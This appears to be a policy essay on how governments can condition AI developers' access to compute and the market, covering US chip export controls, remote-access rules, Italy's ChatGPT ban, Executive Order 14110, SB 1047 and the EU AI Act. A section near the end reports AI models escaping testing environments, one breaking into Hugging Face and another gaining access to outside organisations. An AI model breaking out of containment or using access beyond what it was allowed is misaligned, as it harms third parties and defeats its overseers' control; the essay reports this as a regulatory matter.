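A developer that withdraws a model from a country because of its rules still needs chips to train the next one. Since 2022 the US government has used export law to decide which foreign companies may have the best AI chips. It has done far less to control access to chips at home, where American developers need the same chips and mostly rent them from a few cloud companies.

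### Why governments can control compute

One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, and it buys its most advanced machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Nvidia, the American company that designs the most popular AI chips, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in this supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 makers.

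Installed chips are also hard to hide. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design that researchers use as a unit of measurement, draws about 150 megawatts, so it needs a large grid connection or its own power plant. Its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

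Most of this capacity is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of research on where chips go, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips made there), and about 18% elsewhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the US share at about 75% and China's at 15% in March 2025, but its data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. These shares don't show who uses the chips, because a company in Beijing, for example, can rent a machine in Malaysia.

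Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the frontier developers it tracks do not own the chips they use. A government could therefore reach most American developers through these five companies.

### How American export rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations centre on a control list of more than 3,000 kinds of goods, software and technology, which shows the countries an exporter needs a licence to send each one to. A separate Entity List names foreign companies that exporters need a licence to supply, whatever country the companies are in. The rules also apply to many foreign-made goods. For example, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American software and equipment can require an American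 licence before it goes to China.

Other rules depend on what the buyer will do. An exporter needs a licence for an otherwise unrestricted product if it knows, or has reason to suspect, that the product will help someone make missiles or biological weapons. The US-persons rule requires American citizens and companies to get a licence before they "support" certain activities, even if they export nothing. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that support includes any job or contract that a person knows may help those activities. When Commerce extended the rule to advanced chipmaking in China in October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers.

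The deemed-export rule treats disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but it exempts permanent residents. If Commerce required a licence before Chinese nationals could see a developer's training code, the developer would have to obtain licences for its Chinese engineers, move them to other work or lose them. That would seriously threaten a company that recruits researchers worldwide.

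Writing a new rule takes months, but the bureau can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an is-informed letter. On 26 August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell the A100, then the company's main AI chip, or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The reason was the risk that those countries' armed forces would use the chips. Nvidia told investors that the letter put about $400 million of that quarter's sales at risk. The company complied, and within days the government allowed it to keep developing the H100 with help from China.

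Export orders are a credible threat because companies have few ways to fight them. The 2018 export statute exempts the bureau's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still raise constitutional claims, as Bernstein did over his encryption program. But a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the government can bar the violator from exporting anything. Commerce used the same powers against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

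### Nvidia's redesigned chips

In October 2022 Commerce put the terms of the letter into a general rule. The rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip to China as the A800. Its processing power was unchanged, so Chinese developers lost little.

A year later, Commerce replaced the limits with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new test no longer counted the links between chips. It used total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit was 4,800, with lower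 limits for chips with high computing power for their area. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20.

| Nvidia chip | How Nvidia could sell it to China | What the government did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A800 and H800, 2022–23 | Slower links between chips | Changed the limits in October 2023 |
| H20, 2024 | About 15% of the H100's TPP | Required a licence by letter in April 2025, then agreed in August to grant licences |
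| H200, 2026 | No redesign, because policy had changed | Reviewed each application from January 2026 |

The H20 was poor at training models, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running finished ones. After the April 2025 letter, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. These episodes suggest that engineers will design up to any published limit, and a safety rule based on a measurable threshold would probably have the same problem. A letter is quicker than a published rule and harder to design around, but the recipient cannot plan for it.

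### Security terms for foreign data centres

The Biden administration came close to offering access to chips in exchange for good behaviour. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created an authorisation that let trusted foreign data centres that met certain prerequisites receive controlled chips without a separate licence each time. In its last week in office, the administration extended the idea to most of the world with a rule called the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

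Under the rule, about 18 close allies could buy chips fairly freely. Most other countries had national limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained mostly shut out. Companies that accepted security obligations could build more than the national limits allowed. An American cloud company that wanted the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any single country outside the allied group. The baseline security duties were due to begin on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule also required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

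The diffusion rule was never really tested. Nvidia and several allied governments objected to it, and in May 2025, just before most of its duties began, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The announcement also created confusion about older restrictions. Quartz (2026) reported doubts over whether Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. A year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, under a requirement that predated the diffusion rule.

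Commerce has nevertheless kept attaching conditions to individual sales. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell H200 chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, the seller must guarantee that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and it may ship to China no more than half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep prohibited companies from using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026). These conditions protect American supply and military security, but they show how much a government can demand from a seller that needs a licence.

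### Renting chips from abroad

For years, renting computing time was the simplest way around the chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that selling computing time was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer barred from buying H100s could still legally train a model on thousands of them in Singapore.

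In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks must check theirs, and to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potentially dangerous uses. Commerce had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order behind its AI provisions in January 2025. These requirements would suit safety regulation well because a cloud company already knows who rents a large cluster and for how long, though a customer could hide behind a shell company.

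In November 2026, the government went further with a new rule on remote access, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations could not recall another such case (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule followed allegations about companies such as Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre operator suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

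The rule took effect on 19 November. It works through the hardware. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the other main terms:

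- Data centres that share work as a single system count together towards the limit.
- A later change of use can require a licence, even if the original sale did not.
- Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chips.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need licences, but qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

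Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, which at a typical efficiency of 40% would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. The limit is therefore low enough to stop frontier training. It is less effective against companies that only want to run finished models, because they could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

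### What the rule has done to Chinese developers

After less than three weeks, the evidence is mostly about what companies expect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, thinks the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has already delayed its GLM-5.5 model and may not release it until 2027. But one source attributed part of that delay to American companies' success in stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, rather than to chip restrictions.

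DeepSeek, a third developer, limited free users' long conversations in November to save computing power, as Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*. This shows that chips were scarce, but not that the new rule caused the scarcity. The reaction of data-centre owners is better evidence of the rule's effect. The Business Times reported that Asian operators were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November. The price could have fallen for other reasons, but operators, who need Nvidia's next chips more than they need any one customer, would not be looking for replacements unless they expected to lose Chinese business.

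Smuggling may replace some of the lost access. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute. A large American developer with auditors and public shareholders would struggle to get chips this way.

### Land, power and planning permission

On 14 January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to offer federal land for large AI data centres. In return, developers that leased a site would have had to follow security guidelines, assess the national security implications of the models they developed there, and pay for new clean power. President Trump revoked the order that July and replaced it with one that has no terms on model safety and speeds up permits for projects that cost at least $500 million or add more than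 100 megawatts of demand.

Biden's order would have been a weak lever on its own, because a developer that disliked the terms could build on private land. Conditions on the power supply are harder to avoid. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that use 75 megawatts or more to accept disconnection in a grid emergency, and developers have kept building there. However, utilities generally have to treat similar customers alike, and regulators set connection terms to protect the grid and other customers' bills. A utility that refused power because a developer had skipped an outside audit would probably lose in court unless a new law supported the refusal.

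Developers can also generate their own electricity, though this can require approval from different officials. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre while it waited for more grid power. The turbines required air-pollution permits, and county officials approved 15 turbines in July 2025 despite local protests.

Local governments have stopped more projects than federal officials have. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres, counted $64 billion of American projects that residents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents complained mainly about noise, water and electricity prices. Councils can bargain over these, but conditions under planning law are generally supposed to concern the effects of the building, and a town council has no way to judge a model's safety tests. When Tucson's council unanimously rejected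 a large data centre in August 2025, the developer changed the cooling system and pursued the same site outside the city limits.

### Checking where chips are

In 2025, members of Congress proposed that exported AI chips be able to report their location. A chip could do this by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. For example, a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds and usually much longer. An answer within five milliseconds would show that the chip was not in China.

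Belfield describes a related proposal in which an auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the developer's secrets but means the auditor can't tell what the chip is doing.

Such features could also reduce Nvidia's sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained a tracking device or a remote off switch. Nvidia denied that it contained either, but foreign buyers have reason to worry about a chip that another government can monitor, as they did with the Clipper chip.

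### Subsidies and shares

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. Recipients had to promise not to expand advanced production in China for ten years, and those with large grants had to share unexpectedly high profits. Intel, a struggling American chipmaker, accepted these terms because it needed the money.

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of Intel's unpaid or promised government funding into shares at $20.47 each, which gave the government about 10% of the company. The government took no board seat, agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, and dropped the profit-sharing terms on money it had already paid. A similar stake in an AI developer would give officials little control over safety unless the purchase agreement provided for it, and a developer with plenty of private money does not need to sell shares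 on those terms.

The same month, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in return for export licences. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The arrangement also raised little money, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, so 15% would have been about $7.5 million. For the H200, the administration instead chose a 25% import tariff, which applies when the Taiwanese-made chips enter the United States on their way to China.

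Nvidia had a good argument against the 15% charge but chose not to make it in court. A lawsuit would have taken years, and the government could have refused the licences in the meantime. A regulator could probably get safety promises from a licence applicant in the same way, though the promises would last only as long as the company needed licences.

### Could chips depend on safety practices?

Belfield proposes allowing only developers that accept oversight to assemble enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. These developers would have to notify the government before a run and protect their model weights, and regulators might eventually decide whether they could release the resulting model.

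For data centres abroad, the US government could do much of this under existing law by adding safety terms to export licences. It could, for example, require an American developer that wants to build in the Gulf to accept an outside security audit. But the November 2026 rule exempts qualifying American companies from the new licence requirement in five countries, so the government has given up some of this power over the developers it could most easily regulate.

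The United States would need a new law to make domestic access to compute conditional on safety requirements. The export regulations do not cover a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas, and the president's power to allocate scarce chips under the Defense Production Act is too uncertain to support a permanent system. Congress could require cloud companies to check that a customer has passed an audit before renting it more than a set amount of compute. The law would also have to cover developers that own their data centres, which would otherwise have an advantage over those that rent. It should also set a deadline for decisions and allow appeals.

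Denying a developer new chips would be a severe penalty even if its existing chips kept running. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, the developer's share of the total would fall by about 70% in one year and 91% in two. It could still serve its existing customers, so this threat would be much easier for officials to carry out than a halt to sales. Moving abroad would help little if American export rules covered the chips there too.

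Chipmakers and cloud companies would lose sales whenever a developer failed an audit, and their opposition helped defeat the diffusion rule. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China may also be reluctant to slow any of them down. Unused capacity would weaken the system if the law left out any large supplier, because companies other than the leading developers still hold a lot of compute, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains.

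Foreign chips are not yet a good alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. But the restrictions give China more reason to develop its own chips, as experts argue in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026). A strict American safety rule would give other countries a similar reason, but factories for advanced chips take years to build.

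Better methods are a more immediate problem. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. If progress of this kind cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the 760 chips that would take ten years to train a 10²⁶-operation model today could train an equally capable one in about seven weeks by 2030. The largest developers would still want the newest chips, because the same methods would let them build something better. A chip condition could therefore continue to constrain them but no longer constrain smaller groups that reproduce the dangerous abilities of older models.

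## Voluntary promises, reporting duties and a first ban, 2023–2025

Conditions on chips would reach AI developers through their suppliers. In 2023 governments began to deal with the developers directly, starting with Italy's privacy regulator, which had no specific authority over AI.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed a few subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order used Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban data processing. The president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, and the authority ratified it on 8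 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on people's data and had not told them about it. It also complained that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages, although OpenAI offered it only to people aged 13 or over. Defying the order could have cost OpenAI €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI blocked Italian users and told the authority it was willing to cooperate.

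On 11 April the authority offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. By then OpenAI had made these changes:

- It published an explanation of how it used personal data for training, addressed to non-users as well as users.
- It gave Europeans a form for objecting to that use.
- It let people ask for the deletion of false information about them, because it said it could not reliably correct the model.
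- It asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent.

These changes needed web pages and some staff time. The authority did not make OpenAI retrain its models or remove Italians' data from them. OpenAI might have resisted for much longer if the authority had demanded either.

Italy also brought OpenAI very little revenue at the time. The company later said that a €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies roughly €800,000. OpenAI probably worried more about the rest of Europe, where on 13 April Spain's authority opened its own investigation and the EU's privacy regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT.

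The authority decided on that fine in November 2024 and announced it in December. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also found that OpenAI had not properly reported the March 2023 breach, and ordered the company to run a public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it entirely on 18 March 2026. As ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains, the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

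Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI established itself in Ireland in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. A developer can therefore change its main privacy regulator by moving its European base, which is far cheaper than leaving Europe.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to:

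1. test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal employees
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish their models' abilities, limits and safety test results
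7. research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help people learn about it

The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released. It had no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their promises.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%.

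The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is too high given its scores for individual companies. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, although some of them hardly develop models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the White House's list, and only those two had agreements to share private information with the government.

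The scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ a lot from what they did. A company with excellent security might reasonably keep the details secret and score zero. Some high scores are equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such products passed automatically. All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers.

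The study also had no earlier scores, so it cannot show that the promises changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the second group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. That seems right, since the White House started with companies that were building the largest models and already had safety staff.

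### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made some of this disclosure compulsory. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect three kinds of information from companies developing large models:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model weights, and how they secured them
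- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response

The relevant tests included those of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Section 4.2 required a company to report its results but did not require it to delay a model that had done badly.

The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At a typical efficiency of 40%, a cluster of that size would take about a month to perform 10²⁶ operations.

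The order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole. The Commerce Department later relied on section 705, which lets the government demand information from industry, and sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, commerce secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey required companies to tell the government whenever they trained a new large language model and to share their safety data.

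In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports permanent. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to notify officials every quarter of any large training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and then to answer officials' questions within 30 days. American companies could not have avoided the rule by training models in their foreign branches, which it also covered.

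Commerce thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that virtually no model then in use was large enough to be covered. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about two months of one employee's time for each of 15 companies. No developer sued, probably because a lawsuit would have cost more than the paperwork.

### Was the reporting duty legal?

Politicians and campaigners objected more than the developers did. In February 2024 the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to Raimondo that the Act let the government promote production but not act as a gatekeeper for a new technology. At a hearing the next month, published as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Nancy Mace called the reporting duty illegal and warned that developers might take their technology elsewhere. She also feared that a government file on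 every large AI cluster would give foreign hackers a list of targets. Commerce took this risk seriously and asked for advice on how to store the reports.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes the fullest legal case against the order, arguing that AI was not in short supply and that the order's concerns, such as bias and fraud, had little to do with defence. Mehra also suggests that courts might have applied the clear-authorisation test from *West Virginia v. EPA*.

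The Commerce Department replied in the proposed rule that makers of aircraft, missiles and cybersecurity software were already using AI. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies could supply advanced models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them.

Commerce had the better argument about the survey. Section 705 expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The concerns about bias and fraud that Mehra cites come from other parts of the order, while Section 4.2 covered weapons, cyberattacks and theft. Mehra even accepts that courts would probably let a president demand information about security flaws to guard against foreign adversaries. The permanent reports were harder to defend. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* points out that earlier surveys had described an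 industry at one moment, whereas these reports had no end date.

No court had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and Commerce never finished the rule.

BIS, the Commerce bureau that ran the survey, confirmed that it had collected some answers before then. The Act keeps those answers confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything the companies had not already published.

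Voluntary testing made more information public. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to new models before release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published results from their tests of one model from each company. Unlike the survey, this arrangement let testers examine the models directly, but either company could have stopped cooperating.

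### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried to put stronger duties into law. Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. It was concerned with "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. By the time it passed in late August 2024, it would have required a developer to:

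- write and follow a safety plan, and publish a version of it
- protect the model from theft, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled
- test the model before release, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and required companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify their customers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that used $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop, which would have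 mattered more than the penalty to a company with a profitable model on the market.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress warned Governor Gavin Newsom that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Anthropic, which had won several amendments, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

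Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. This is a good reply to the claim that companies would move, but a weaker one to the warning that they would withhold models. But California had about 39 million people and many of the industry's best customers, so withholding models there would have been worthwhile only if the duties were very expensive.

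Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to large models even for trivial tasks. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against curtailing innovation.

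Newsom's point about small models was fair, but it was a reason to cover more models rather than leave the largest ones unregulated. His argument about how models are used suits risks such as biased hiring software. It is less convincing for stolen weights or help with a biological weapon, because a developer that waits to see how people use the model may act too late. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he later signed a narrower law.

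### Why Italy got results

The reporting duty Biden imposed lasted less than 15 months because it depended on an executive order, which the next president could cancel without Congress. The companies' promises to the White House outlasted the order, but they contained little that could be repealed. The Italian authority's powers came from EU legislation, so a new Italian government could not revoke them.

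A statute was not enough by itself, since the ban and the fine rested on the same law and only the ban worked. It worked because it applied as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company changed its product before any judge had considered the case. OpenAI had time to challenge the fine in court, where it won.

A ban changes a developer's behaviour quickly only if the developer wants to return to the market. In January 2025 the authority imposed another ban, on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek did not hurry to meet the authority's demands as OpenAI had.

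## AI safety statutes backed by fines, 2024–2026

In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator had to use a general data-protection law against OpenAI because Europe had no law on frontier models. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had each passed one. All four laws rely mainly on fines, but for a company of Anthropic's size, the maximum fine under the European law would be about a thousand times the maximum under California's.

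### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act became law in August 2024. Its separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, require every developer to document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples.

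The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The 760 H100 chips that would need ten years to reach Biden's threshold could reach the European one in a single year. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is not dangerous. It must then:

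- evaluate the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the data centres that hold it from attack

Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that turns these duties into specific steps. For example, the Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay". The code allows two days for a first report if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and ten days for a death.

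OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta, which has to prove in some other way that it meets them.

### What the Commission can do

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year, as Tech Policy Press explains. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to:

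1. demand documents and information
2. evaluate a model itself, with access to the model and if necessary its source code
3. require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk
4. restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw it
5. fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher

The Commission can also impose the fine on a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

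Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover makes it much lower for a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic's 2025 sales were probably $5 billion or less, so a fine in December 2026 could be at most about $150 million. A fine in 2027 would depend on its 2026 sales, which had reached $33.2 billion by September, and could be $1 billion or more.

The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models throughout the EU, wherever a developer has its European base, so the Act also avoids the weakness that undid Italy's fine. Developers can still challenge the Commission's fines in the EU's courts.

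The Commission may not have enough people to use these powers well. The Next Web reported that the enforcing unit had 36 staff when the powers began, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 outside experts advises the staff. The largest developers employ thousands of people, although a regulator can read a developer's test results with a smaller staff.

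### Models that broke out of their tests

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

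The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. According to the European Commission, the expert panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Nobody has yet found that either company broke the law.

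The developers' best defence is probably the EU AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that this puts the tests outside the Commission's authority. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt when it first reported the enquiries.

Bloomberg's sources said the break-outs could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is reasonable for a model already on sale, because the duty to assess its risks continues after release, but it is much weaker for an unreleased model. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that developers deliberately run outside the laboratory, and these companies did not intend their models to get out. OpenAI can also point out that its models attacked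 Hugging Face before 2 August, the date the Commission gained the power to fine it.

If the companies are right, the Act has a serious gap, because a model that can escape its test environment can do damage before anyone sells it.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

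All three statutes cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and protect their models' weights. When they release a model, they must also publish a report on its risks and any outside evaluation. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers.

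| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

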